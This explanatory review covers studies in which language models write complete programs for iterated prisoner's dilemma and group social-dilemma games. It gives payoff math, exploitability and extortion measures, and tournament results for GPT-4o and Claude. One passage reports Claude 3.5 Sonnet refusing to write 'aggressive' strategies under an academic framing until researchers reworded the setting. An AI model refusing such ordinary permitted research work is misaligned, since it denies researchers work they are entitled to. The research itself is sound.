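# Measuring how cooperative and how exploitable the strategies written by language models are

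## The games, and how a model's strategy becomes a program

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates. For example, when fishing crews share a lake, each crew earns more by taking more fish, but the stock collapses if every crew does so. Game theorists turn such situations into games with numerical payoffs, in which every player chooses to cooperate or defect in each round.

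Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now play these games. People have begun to hand tasks to these systems, which will have to share resources with one another. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of many AI assistants using one online service that limits requests. Each assistant could serve its own user best by sending as many requests as it can, but if they all do this, the service degrades for everyone.

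Researchers usually ask a model for one move at a time. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) instead asked models to write a complete strategy before play, turned each strategy into a computer program and let the programs play. A written strategy is thus a program, produced by a language model, that chooses each move based on the game's history so far. Researchers can read such a program, run it thousands of times and test it on every possible history of a short game. They do this to measure how much the strategies cooperate, how far they exploit others and how far others could exploit them.

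### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma has two players, who choose at the same time. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But two defectors score 1 each, while two cooperators score 3 each. In the iterated version, the same two players meet for many rounds (1,000 per match in the 2025 experiments), so a player can respond to a defection in the next round. This gives both players a reason to cooperate as long as they expect enough rounds to come, but not in a round that both know is the last.

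The experiments ran on the Axelrod library, open-source software for this game. Its namesake, the political scientist Robert Axelrod, invited strategies from collaborators around the world for a tournament in the 1980s, according to the Axelrod documentation's *Background to Axelrod’s Tournament*. The library now holds more than 250 strategies, as *A new preprint* (2025) reports. Five simple ones serve as reference points:

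- Always cooperate and always defect make the same move in every round, whatever the opponent does.
- Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once, and defects in every round after that.
- Random picks a move by chance in each round, here with equal odds.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tit for tat as "nice", "retaliatory" and "forgiving": it opens with cooperation, answers a defection at once, and returns to cooperation as soon as the opponent does. Grim trigger lacks the last property. The payoff rules imply the following averages per round in a long match, for the strategy at the left of each row:

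| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit for tat | Grim trigger | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Tit for tat | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Grim trigger | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Random | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 2.25 |

Always defect earns 5 points per round against an unconditional cooperator, but it gains almost nothing extra against tit for tat. Over 1,000 rounds it beats tit for tat by 1,004 points to 999, while two tit-for-tat players would have earned 3,000 each. So a strategy can win every match it plays and still finish with a low total.

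Some matches add noise, a fixed chance (10% in these experiments) that a chosen move turns into its opposite. Noise exposes differences between strategies that look identical without it. If one move flips in a match between two tit-for-tat players, they take turns defecting on each other and average 2.5 per round until another flip changes the pattern. In a match between two grim triggers, a single flip ends cooperation for good. Each then earns about 1.3 per round, slightly more than 1 because later flips turn some defections into cooperation.

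### Three games for larger groups

Tit for tat depends on having one opponent to copy. In a group, a player who defects in response to one free-rider also hurts everyone who cooperated. Willis and colleagues therefore chose three group games with different structures for their 2026 study, each lasting 20 rounds by default. In the formulas below, n is the number of players, c is the number who cooperate in the round, and d is 1 for a player who defects and 0 for one who cooperates.

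In the public goods game each cooperator pays one unit into a common pot. The pot doubles, and all players share it equally, including those who paid nothing:

payoff = 2c/n + d

With four players, each gets 2 if everyone cooperates and 1 if everyone defects. A lone defector gets 2.5 and leaves the other three with 1.5 each. In a group of n players, defecting always raises a player's own payoff by 1 − 2/n and lowers the group's total by 1. The private gain is 0.5 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64, because in the larger group nearly all the benefit of a player's contribution goes to the other players.

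The collective risk game has a threshold. Players contribute to a fund against a disaster, and the fund suffices if at least half of them pay:

payoff = 2 + d if c ≥ n/2, and d otherwise

In this game, the group does best when exactly half the players cooperate. With four players, two cooperators then earn 2 each and two defectors earn 3 each, for a total of 10, compared with 8 if everyone cooperates and 4 if everyone defects. The total is lowest, at 3, when there is a single cooperator, who contributes and gets nothing. The game fits the usual definition of a social dilemma only loosely. A player whose contribution decides whether the group reaches the threshold earns 2 by contributing and 1 by refusing, so defecting is better only when the others reach the threshold without that player or would miss it anyway. Much of the difficulty is in coordinating who contributes when the players can't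 communicate.

The common pool resource game is the fishing lake. A stock S starts at its maximum, K = 4n. Each player takes a share of it, and a defector takes twice as much as a cooperator:

payoff = (S/2n) × (1 + d)

After the harvest, S′ = S × c/2n remains. It then regrows, up to the maximum:

next stock = the smaller of K and S′ + 2S′(1 − S′/K)

For four players the maximum is 16, and one round from a full stock can go in five ways:

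| Cooperators | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets | Left after harvest | Stock next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | – | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 0 | – | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If all four players cooperate, each earns 2 and half the stock remains. It then regrows to 16, so the group can repeat this for all 20 rounds and earn 40 each. If all four defect, each earns 4 once and nothing afterwards, because an empty stock cannot regrow. One cooperator is enough to keep the stock from emptying. If a group began cooperating fully at a stock of 5.5, the stock would climb to 7.3, then 9.3, then 11.2. Early moves therefore matter far more in this game than in the other two, where a bad round doesn't affect later payoffs.

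### From prompt to program

The production of a written strategy takes six steps, with small differences between studies.

1. The researchers send the model a description of the game. For the public goods game it contains the moves, the payoff formula and three worked examples with six players. It leaves the number of players open, so a single strategy has to serve a group of 4 as well as one of 256.
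2. They request an attitude, the disposition that the strategy should show. In 2025 the options were aggressive, cooperative and neutral. The first version of the group study asked for collective or exploitative strategies; a revised version asked for collective or selfish ones and varied the wording with synonyms such as "altruistic" and "opportunistic". The researchers leave these words undefined, on the view that real users would do the same.
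3. The model writes a plan in natural language, with pseudocode if it likes. The group prompt requires exact rules for cooperating and defecting, including the first and last rounds. It also warns that the opponents are independent strategies from other AI systems, with no communication and no shared norms.
4. A model, either the same one or another, translates the plan into Python.
5. The researchers check that the code runs and is safe to execute, and they repair or replace programs that fail.
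6. The surviving programs form a fixed set, from which every later experiment draws.

Willis and colleagues used a fixed set of strategies partly because running arbitrary code from a model is risky, and they preferred to check one collection by hand rather than generate new programs during the experiments. They collected 25 strategies per attitude, 75 in all, for each model and each prompt style, which affects the results. The group study used 512 per attitude.

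Models sometimes refuse to write the strategies researchers request. One of the 2025 prompts disguised the dilemma as a story, which in an early draft was about academics who could share or hide their findings. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for that setting. The researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering, and refusals were no longer a problem. An "aggressive" set therefore contains the strategies a model was willing to write under a framing it accepted.

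### A published program

In the revised version of their group study, Willis and colleagues print, for each model and attitude, the public goods program whose behaviour lies closest to the average of its set. The shortest comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, with the word "altruistic" in the prompt. Without its comments and class wrapper, and with shorter names, it amounts to this:

```python
def next_move(history):
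    if history.round_number == 0:
        return C
    share = history.opponent_cooperators[-1] / (n_players - 1)
    if share >= 0.5:
        return C
    if share >= 0.25:
        return C if random() < 0.7 else D
    if share >= 0.1:
        return C if random() < 0.4 else D
    return C if random() < 0.25 else D
```

The program cooperates in the first round. After that, its choice depends only on the share of opponents who cooperated in the previous round. If at least half did, it cooperates. If fewer did, it cooperates with a probability that drops from 70% to 40% to 25% as the share falls. In a group of four, the share can only be none, a third, two thirds or all, so the 40% probability is never used.

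Against three players who always defect, the program cooperates in the first round and then in an average of a quarter of the remaining 19, for an average total of 5.75 rounds. Each time it cooperates, it earns half a unit less than it would by defecting, and each of the other players gains half a unit. The program has no special rule for the final round. It also doesn't track which players have cooperated, and it couldn't, because players in this version of the game learn only how many opponents cooperated.

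The typical selfish program from the same model defects in the first two rounds and in the last round. In the rounds between, it cooperates only some of the time, and only if at least two opponents cooperated in the previous round. In a group of four, it cooperates half the time if three opponents did and a quarter of the time if two did.

### Why researchers collect programs instead of moves

Anyone who receives a written strategy can inspect it before use, which Willis and colleagues list first among the method's advantages. For example, the typical collective program from GPT-5.4 Mini, an OpenAI model, cooperates as long as at least half the group, itself included, cooperated in the previous round. If four copies of this program play together and fewer than half cooperate in any round, all four defect in every round after that. A reader can find this problem in the code in a few minutes,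 but could not find it by watching games in which it doesn't occur.

The second reason is cost. A tournament of 75 strategies has 2,775 pairings, which at 1,000 rounds each makes 5.55 million moves, and the 2025 study ran 20 such tournaments for each set. With written strategies, the model only has to write 75 plans and translate them into code. In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) generated 1,800 strategies from four Chinese models for $39.90. The saving made the group study possible, since one 20-round game among 256 players would take 5,120 queries if a model chose every move.

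The third reason rests on a finding that is now dated. Caoyun Fan and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models did badly when they had to choose moves from a record of past play, and even failed to notice that an opponent was simply copying them. Code can read the record for the model. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, a peer-reviewed short version of the 2025 study, note that many strategies contained functions that detect simple patterns accurately. But the 2024 finding concerns models from that year or earlier, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do with a move history. Researchers still use the older design. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), the model sees the payoffs and the last ten rounds before each choice.

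Willis and colleagues also argue that asking a model for a "selfish" or "collective" strategy resembles real use, because they expect AI assistants to ask users for general preferences and then act without consulting them on details. The resemblance is partial, because an assistant in use could keep reasoning during the interaction and talk to the other assistants, and a fixed program can do neither. Separate experiments are needed to test whether a model's programs match the way it plays when it chooses each move.

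Other groups have adopted the approach. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models also write a specification and then the Python code. In *Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators*, models write complete, readable programs and improve them between tournaments.

### Design choices that affect the results

The studies differ in who writes the code and in what happens to code that fails. In May 2026, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) extended the two-player study to four newer models and changed the coding rule. *Not a Monolith* followed in August with another rule.

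| Study | Who writes the code | What happens to a faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues, 2025, two players | GPT-4o, for every model | Repair by hand if the intention is clear; otherwise a new strategy |
| Willis and colleagues, 2026, groups | The model that wrote the plan | New code from the same plan; errors of logic stay in |
| Zúñiga Bolívar, May 2026, two players | The model that wrote the plan | Regeneration until 25 programs run |
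| Zúñiga Bolívar, August 2026, two players | GPT-5.4 Mini, for every model | Regeneration until 25 programs run |

Small decisions in the code can change behaviour. Suppose the plan for a group of four is to cooperate if two players cooperated in the last round, which leaves open whether the player counts itself. The typical collective program from GPT-5.4 Mini counts itself, while the one from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with the same threshold of two, counts only its opponents. After a round in which the program and only one opponent cooperated, the first program cooperates again and the second defects.

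If each model codes its own plans, a difference between two models may come from their programming as much as from their strategic leanings. Zúñiga Bolívar concedes this about the May study. Having one model code all the plans removes the programming difference, but it puts that model's coding habits into every program. The August paper wrongly presents its single coder as a correction of the original 2025 design, in which GPT-4o already coded the plans of both models.

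Zúñiga Bolívar also tested how much the coder matters by having DeepSeek V4 translate 8 of every 75 plans into programs again, then repeating a simulation in which successful strategies spread. The share of runs that ended with only aggressive strategies changed by at most 4 percentage points. But in 5 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, the type of strategy that won most often switched between cooperative and neutral. Those contests were close, and chance variation between runs could account for some of the switches. About nine tenths of the programs stayed the same, so a complete change of coder could have larger effects.

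When researchers repair a program by hand, their interpretation of the model's plan influences the code. This suits a study of the intended strategy, but it hides mistakes that would appear if someone ran the code unchanged. Willis and colleagues (2026) instead left faulty logic in place because they wanted to study the model's actual behaviour.

Replacing failed plans can also bias a set of strategies. Two of the weaker models in the first version of the group study, Llama 3.1 70b and Mistral 7b, could not turn some of their plans into working code in a reasonable number of attempts. The researchers had each model write 600 plans and kept only those that led to working programs. They expect that this favoured simple strategies, so these two models' programs are probably simpler overall than the full set of plans they wrote.

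## Definitions of cooperation, exploitation and exploitability

Four quantities describe how cooperative a program is and how easily others can take advantage of it, and people often run them together:

- The cooperation rate is the share of a strategy's moves that are cooperative, against stated opponents.
- The payoff margin is the strategy's score minus its opponent's score in the same match. A strategy that gains a positive margin by cooperating less than its opponent exploits that opponent.
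- The payoff against a copy is what a program earns when it plays an identical program.
- The loss to a best-replying opponent is what a strategy gives up to someone who knows the program and makes the moves that earn the most against it. Exploitability is the usual name for this, though it has several definitions.

The table gives all four for matches of 1,000 rounds without noise. The figures for random are averages, and the best-replying opponent knows which round is last.

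| Strategy | Cooperation rate against random | Margin against always defect | Payoff against a copy | Best replier's payoff | Own payoff against best replier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | −5,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tit for tat | 50% | −5 | 3,000 | 3,002 | 2,997 |
| Grim trigger | 0.2% | −5 | 3,000 | 3,002 | 2,997 |
| Random | 50% | −2,500 | 2,250 | 3,000 | 500 |

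Tit for tat and grim trigger match in every column except the cooperation rate. Against a random opponent, grim trigger cooperates in only two rounds on average.

### Cooperation rates depend on the opponents

In a 1,000-round match, tit for tat cooperates in every round against always cooperate but only in the first against always defect, so its cooperation rate depends mostly on its opponents. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reran the 63 programs people submitted to Axelrod around 1980. Tit for tat cooperated 92.2% of the time and came first, with 2.878 points per round. More cooperation didn't bring a higher score. Danny Champion's entry cooperated 95.4% of the time and came 12th, while Paul Harrington's cooperated 80.2% of the time and came fifth.

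The best cooperation rate also changes with the rules. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, ran 45,686 tournaments with fields drawn at random from 195 strategies. The feature that best predicted a strategy's rank was its cooperation rate relative to the rest of the field. In ordinary tournaments, strategies did best when they cooperated about as often as the median strategy. If a match could end after any round, they did best when they cooperated about a tenth as often as the median strategy.

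A single cooperation rate also doesn't show when a strategy cooperates. Tit for tat and a random strategy both cooperate half the time against a random opponent, but only tit for tat responds to the opponent's moves. Measuring the rate separately after each of the four possible outcomes of a round shows this difference.

### Winning matches and scoring points

In the prisoner's dilemma, the margin follows from the number of times each player defects. Two players who make the same move score the same, and a player who defects on a cooperator gains 5 points on that player. So, over a whole match:

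margin = 5 × (own defections − opponent's defections)

Tit for tat answers every defection except a defection in the last round. It therefore loses by exactly 5 points if the opponent defects in that round, and draws otherwise.

A count of wins ignores the margin, so beating tit for tat by 5 points counts as much as beating always cooperate by 5,000. The strategies that win most often may therefore not score highest. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) reports a tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times. Always defect won about 162 of its 175 matches per tournament, while the strategy with the highest average score won about 48. None of the 15 top scorers was among the 15 strategies with the most wins.

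The payoff against a copy has a different weakness, because a program may recognise its copy. A handshake strategy opens with a fixed sequence of moves, cooperates with any opponent that plays the same sequence and defects against everyone else. If the sequence is cooperation then defection, two copies earn 2,998 each over 1,000 rounds, almost as much as two unconditional cooperators. Such programs can arise without anyone designing them. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) found handshakes among strategies they had trained to survive in a simulated population.

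A model's self-play results can differ from the payoff each of its programs gets against a copy of itself. Self-play pairs different programs written by the same model, and these may use different handshakes, or one may punish a defection that another would forgive.

### Best replies, and two meanings of exploitability

The best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate for 999 rounds and defect in the last. This earns 999 × 3 + 5 = 3,002 points and leaves tit for tat with 2,997. Defecting earlier gains 2 points, but tit for tat then defects in the next round, and the opponent loses at least as many points as it gained. An opponent who doesn't know when the match ends can do no better than cooperate throughout. The best reply to a strategy that always cooperates is to defect in every round.

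Researchers who study poker and similar games use exploitability as a standard measure of a strategy's quality. It compares the payoffs when an opponent plays the best reply to the strategy with the payoffs in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines exploitability as how much more the best-replying opponent earns than in equilibrium. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) starts from how much less the player earns against that opponent than in equilibrium. The two definitions give the same number because both works define the measure for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss.

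In the prisoner's dilemma they come apart. If both players know that a match lasts 1,000 rounds, every Nash equilibrium leads to mutual defection throughout, for 1,000 points each. Measured from there, the two definitions give:

| Strategy | Opponent's gain above equilibrium | Own loss below equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 2,002 | −1,997 |
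| Random | 2,000 | 500 |

If exploitability is measured by the opponent's gain, tit for tat is slightly more exploitable than a program that moves at random, and always defect is not exploitable at all. But the opponent makes most of its gain against tit for tat by cooperating, and tit for tat itself scores 1,997 points more than it would in equilibrium.

Another problem is that matches without a known end may have no single equilibrium payoff to subtract. Game theorists have shown that if further rounds are likely enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs of at least 1 each can arise in some equilibrium.

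A more general version avoids this baseline and instead adds up how much each player could gain by switching to a best reply. *ApproxED* (2023) explains that this sum is zero exactly when the pair is in equilibrium. Over 1,000 rounds, the sum is 4 points for two copies of tit for tat, 4,000 for two unconditional cooperators, and zero for two unconditional defectors. But it applies to a pair of strategies, not to a single strategy, and it measures the players' incentive to change, so it can be zero even when the outcome is terrible.

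Another possible measure is the lowest score that any opponent could inflict on a strategy. Always defect scores at least 1 point per round, or 1,000 in total, and tit for tat scores at least 999. An opponent can hold tit for tat to 999 only by defecting in every round, and it then scores 1,004 instead of the 3,002 it could have scored. In a zero-sum game, the opponent that maximizes its own score also does the most damage, but in a social dilemma these can be different opponents.

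For written strategies, it is therefore most informative to give both players' payoffs when the strategy meets its best reply, as in the first table, and to state whether the opponent knows which round is last. Mutual cooperation, which earns each player 3,000 points, is a better reference point than equilibrium. Relative to mutual cooperation, always cooperate scores 3,000 points less against its best reply, which scores 2,000 more. Tit for tat scores 3 points less, and its best reply scores 2 more.

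### Zero-determinant strategies

A player's best reply to a strategy can also favour that strategy. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found strategies that take an unfair share of the points, even when the opponent does best by cooperating.

Suppose a player considers only the previous round when choosing a move. After the opening move, four probabilities describe the player's strategy, one for cooperating after each possible outcome of that round. Press and Dyson showed that some choices of these probabilities force a linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the opponent does. They called the resulting strategies zero-determinant because the proof makes the determinant of a certain matrix equal to zero.

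An extortionate strategy is a zero-determinant strategy that enforces

s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1)

where s_X is the strategy's own average payoff per round, s_Y is the opponent's, and χ (the Greek letter chi) is greater than 1. Both players would get 1 from mutual defection, and the extortioner takes χ times as much of the surplus above that as the opponent does. Press and Dyson's example has χ = 3:

| Previous round (own move, opponent's move) | Probability of cooperating next | Expected change in cooperation | Own payoff − 1 | Opponent's payoff − 1 |
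|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 | 4 |
| Defect, cooperate | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 | −1 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column gives the change in the player's probability of cooperating from the last move to the next. After mutual cooperation, for instance, the player has just cooperated and does so again with probability 22/26, so the change is 22/26 − 1 = −4/26. In each row, this change equals the fourth column minus three times the fifth, all divided by 26. For mutual cooperation, that is (2 − 3 × 2)/26 = −4/26.

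*Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) explains why this fixes the relation between the scores. A player's switches between cooperation and defection must alternate in direction, so over a long match the changes average out to zero. The average of the fourth column must then equal three times the average of the fifth, which is the extortion relation. This holds for any opponent, including one who remembers the whole match or switches strategies every round.

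When the extortioner plays against always cooperate, only two rows of the table occur. The extortioner stops cooperating with probability 4/26 and resumes with probability 7/26, so it cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds on average. It earns 41/11 (about 3.73) per round, and the cooperator earns 21/11 (about 1.91). These payoffs exceed 1 by 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of three to one.

An opponent can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's too, so its best reply is full cooperation, except near the end of a match. Press and Dyson simulated an opponent who kept making small changes that raised its own score against an extortioner with χ = 5. The opponent reached full cooperation in every run, although they didn't prove that it always would. A larger χ brings the extortioner at most 4.33 points per round, and it pushes the opponent's reward for cooperating towards 1, where the opponent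 has no reason left to cooperate.

Two copies of the extortioner earn only 1 each, because each one's surplus must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both are zero. Even if they open with cooperation, they reach mutual defection after about seven rounds on average, and neither cooperates again. Tit for tat fits the same formula with χ = 1, so it and its opponent get equal scores in a long match. When it plays the extortioner, both relations hold only if each player scores 1.

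Some zero-determinant strategies fix the opponent's score at a chosen value, which can be anything from 1 to 3. By Press and Dyson's formula, cooperating with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, in the order of the table, gives every opponent 2 points per round, so every strategy is a best reply. The player's own score can still range from 0.75 against always defect to 3.67 against always cooperate. In such a case, knowing that an opponent plays a best reply isn't enough to determine the loss.

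Real opponents may also refuse to give in. Press and Dyson compare extortion to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Hilbe and colleagues describe experiments in which people played against an extortionate or a generous program without knowing what they were playing against. The extortionate program outscored each person it played, but the generous one earned more on average, because many people accepted a lower score rather than let the extortionate program profit. People who were told they were playing a computer program cooperated equally with both.

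### Partners and rivals

Hilbe and colleagues use the payoffs that a strategy allows to define two classes:

- A partner earns 3 per round against its copy and never lets an opponent average more than 3. An opponent can reach 3 only if the partner also gets 3.
- A rival never scores less than its opponent, whoever the opponent is.

Tit for tat and grim trigger are partners if the match is likely to go on long enough, while always defect and the extortioners are rivals. A partner never defects first. In matches of finite expected length, a rival never cooperates first, so two rivals defect on each other in every round. Always cooperate belongs to neither class, because an opponent can get a payoff of 5 in every round by defecting against it.

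Generous tit for tat sometimes cooperates after a defection. With the payoffs used here, it is a partner only if it forgives less than a third of defections. An opponent who defects once gains 2 points immediately, then loses 3 points in the next round if the strategy retaliates. If the strategy forgives a third of defections, the expected loss is 2 points, which equals the gain.

Win-stay lose-shift repeats its move after earning 3 or 5 and changes it after earning 0 or 1. It is a partner in some prisoner's dilemmas, but with these payoffs it narrowly fails to meet the definition. Against always defect, it alternates between cooperating and defecting and earns an average of 0.5 per round, while always defect earns 3.

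In an endless match that gives every round equal weight, tit for tat is both a partner and a rival. In a match of 1,000 rounds, strictly speaking, it is neither, because an informed opponent can beat it by 5 points and earn 2 more than the 3,000 points from mutual cooperation. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* identifies other strategies that are both partners and rivals in endless matches, but they are a tiny fraction of the strategies with a memory of three rounds.

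Few programs will exactly meet the definition of a partner or a rival. Even among strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move, one with randomly chosen cooperation probabilities has zero chance of being either. Hilbe and colleagues therefore allowed a tolerance when they counted partners and rivals in their simulations, and anyone who classifies strategies written by language models this way also has to choose a tolerance.

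### Measuring how close a program is to extortion

Most written strategies use more than the last round, and a reader can't always tell from the code whether a program extorts its opponents. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, measure it from match records instead:

1. Run the program against an opponent, and count how often it cooperates after each of the four outcomes.
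2. Convert the four rates into expected changes in cooperation, as in the table for χ = 3.
3. Find the numbers α and β for which α × (own payoff − 1) + β × (opponent's payoff − 1) comes closest to those changes.
4. Add up the squares of the four remaining errors, and calculate χ as −β/α.

A sum of zero means that the measured behaviour fits a zero-determinant relation of this form exactly, and a χ above 1 then means extortion. Both numbers are needed to identify extortion. Always defect, for example, has a small error of 0.059, but it is not an extortioner because its fitted χ is −2.9. The method works well for known extortioners, and it gave a χ of 3.9998 for a strategy whose true χ is 4.

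Short matches can give misleading results. In one 20-round example, an extortioner that on average cooperates half the time after its opponent defects did so in only one of five cases. In their validation runs, Knight and colleagues used 2,000 rounds per match and repeated each match 60 times.

When an outcome never occurs in a match, the researchers fill in the program's overall cooperation rate for it. Tit for tat never retaliates against a cooperative opponent, so its measured rates are all 1, the same as those of always cooperate. Its true probabilities fit the relation perfectly with χ = 1, yet its average error in a tournament of 204 strategies was 0.773. The method describes how a program behaved towards one opponent, and the program may act differently against another.

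The highest-scoring strategies in this tournament behaved like extortioners towards weak opponents and cooperated with strong ones. An average over all opponents would hide this difference, so Knight and colleagues also looked at how the error varied between opponents.

### What each measure misses

The extortioner with χ = 3 earns 3.73 points per round against a best-replying opponent, which cooperates until the final rounds. This is well above the 3 that tit for tat can expect. The extortioner won 86% of its matches in the tournament of 204 strategies but came 202nd, with 1.81 points per round, while tit for tat came 69th with 2.64 without winning a match. The best-reply test assumes an opponent that cooperates despite being extorted, but many strategies in the tournament defected instead. The margin doesn't reflect this failure, because an extortioner locked in mutual defection still doesn't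 lose.

Its payoff of 1 against a copy reveals the problem. But that measure would rank always cooperate highest, with 3, even though any opponent can leave it with nothing by defecting. The library's Handshake strategy came last of 204, even though such strategies are designed to recognise copies of themselves.

The extortioner seems fairly friendly if judged by its cooperation rate, which is 64% against always cooperate. A program that cooperated at random 64% of the time would produce the same payoffs in that match. But against always defect, the random program would average 0.36 per round, while the extortioner soon stops cooperating and then gets 1 per round.

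Researchers also use measures that combine payoffs across strategies, such as the index of aggressive to cooperative payoffs in the 2025 study by Willis and colleagues. For groups, they use welfare efficiency, which is the total payoff rescaled so that 0 is the lowest total the game allows and 1 is the highest. The extortioner and an unconditional cooperator together score 0.91 on this scale, although the extortioner gets nearly twice as many points as the cooperator.

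## Tournaments between strategies written by the same model

In a round-robin tournament every strategy plays every other, so researchers get cooperation rates and payoffs for thousands of pairings at once. In January 2025 Willis and colleagues ran such tournaments with strategies from OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models at the time. Each strategy played only strategies written by the same model, so a weak result for one attitude can come from the strategies with that attitude or from their opponents.

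With 25 strategies for each of the three attitudes, a tournament has 300 pairings within each attitude and 625 between any two attitudes. The researchers averaged the results of these 1,000-round matches into head-to-head payoffs, the points per round that one attitude earns against another. They did this separately for three styles of prompt:

- The default prompt describes the game and asks for a strategy with a given attitude.
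- The self-critique prompt, which the researchers call Refine, begins in the same way. The model then lists criticisms of its own strategy and rewrites it to take them into account.
- The prose prompt tells one of four stories with the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, such as a diplomatic negotiation over trade protocols, and avoids the vocabulary of game theory. The model writes a general strategy for the story, then reads the rules of the game and converts its strategy into one that fits them.

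The researchers intended the stories to hide the game's structure, but both models seemed to recognise it and used ideas from game theory under all three prompts. Claude's strategies often compared their own running total with the opponent's, while GPT-4o's did not. A program that makes this comparison can defect to protect its margin over the opponent, even when defecting lowers its own total.

The researchers repeated each tournament 20 times, which averages out chance within the matches but not chance in which 25 strategies a model wrote for each attitude. A model asked for another 25 could write a different set, and the published tables include no margins of error for this.

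### Whether the programs follow the requested attitude

A tournament of "aggressive" and "cooperative" strategies is informative only if the programs behave as labelled. Willis and colleagues checked this with cooperation rates, which they published for the default prompt without noise. Each row shows how often strategies with one attitude cooperated against each kind of opponent.

| | GPT-4o, against aggressive | GPT-4o, against cooperative | GPT-4o, against neutral | Claude 3.5, against aggressive | Claude 3.5, against cooperative | Claude 3.5, against neutral |
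|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 30% | 26% | 28% | 21% | 15% | 18% |
| Cooperative | 37% | 100% | 99% | 16% | 99% | 98% |
| Neutral | 42% | 99% | 99% | 17% | 99% | 99% |

The aggressive programs clearly differ from the rest. They usually defected in the first round. Against cooperative opponents, GPT-4o's aggressive programs cooperated in about a quarter of rounds, and Claude's in fewer. The cooperative programs usually cooperated in the first round and then played much like tit for tat, so they almost never defected against each other. These are averages over 25 programs, and the researchers don't guarantee that every program in the aggressive group is aggressive.

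Neutral programs behaved almost exactly like cooperative ones. GPT-4o's neutral programs cooperated more with aggressors than its cooperative programs did (42% against 37%). In the full paper, Willis and colleagues suggest that the models may have trouble telling the two attitudes apart in this game, or may lean towards cooperation even when nobody asks for it. They suspect that fine-tuning, the later training that developers use to align a model with human values, produced such a lean. The short version, which covers only GPT-4o, gives only the second explanation.

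A simpler possibility is that the model, given a neutral request, picks a strategy for its expected score, and tit for tat is the most famous successful strategy for this game. A model with no preference for cooperation could therefore write it. Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning would help separate these explanations, but the study doesn't include this comparison.

Claude's aggressive programs cooperated more with each other (21%) than its cooperative programs cooperated with them (16%). Willis and colleagues found that some of the aggressive programs try cooperating after a long run of mutual defection. The cooperative programs seem to have been less likely to resume cooperating once an opponent had defected. So asking Claude for cooperation produced programs that cooperate with cooperators but aren't lenient towards other opponents.

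### Defection without exploitation

The payoffs for the same tournaments, in points per round for the strategy named in the row, are:

| | GPT-4o, against aggressive | GPT-4o, against cooperative | GPT-4o, against neutral | Claude 3.5, against aggressive | Claude 3.5, against cooperative | Claude 3.5, against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.44 |
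| Cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 | 2.99 | 1.41 | 2.99 | 2.98 |
| Neutral | 1.55 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 1.47 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

GPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 2.09 points per round against its cooperative ones, which earned 1.55, an advantage of 540 points over a match. Claude's aggressive strategies earned 1.42 and their cooperative opponents 1.41, an advantage of about 10 points. Against neutral strategies, Claude's aggressive ones fell slightly behind, with 1.44 to 1.47. Claude's aggressive strategies exploited their opponents less successfully than GPT-4o's even though they defected more often.

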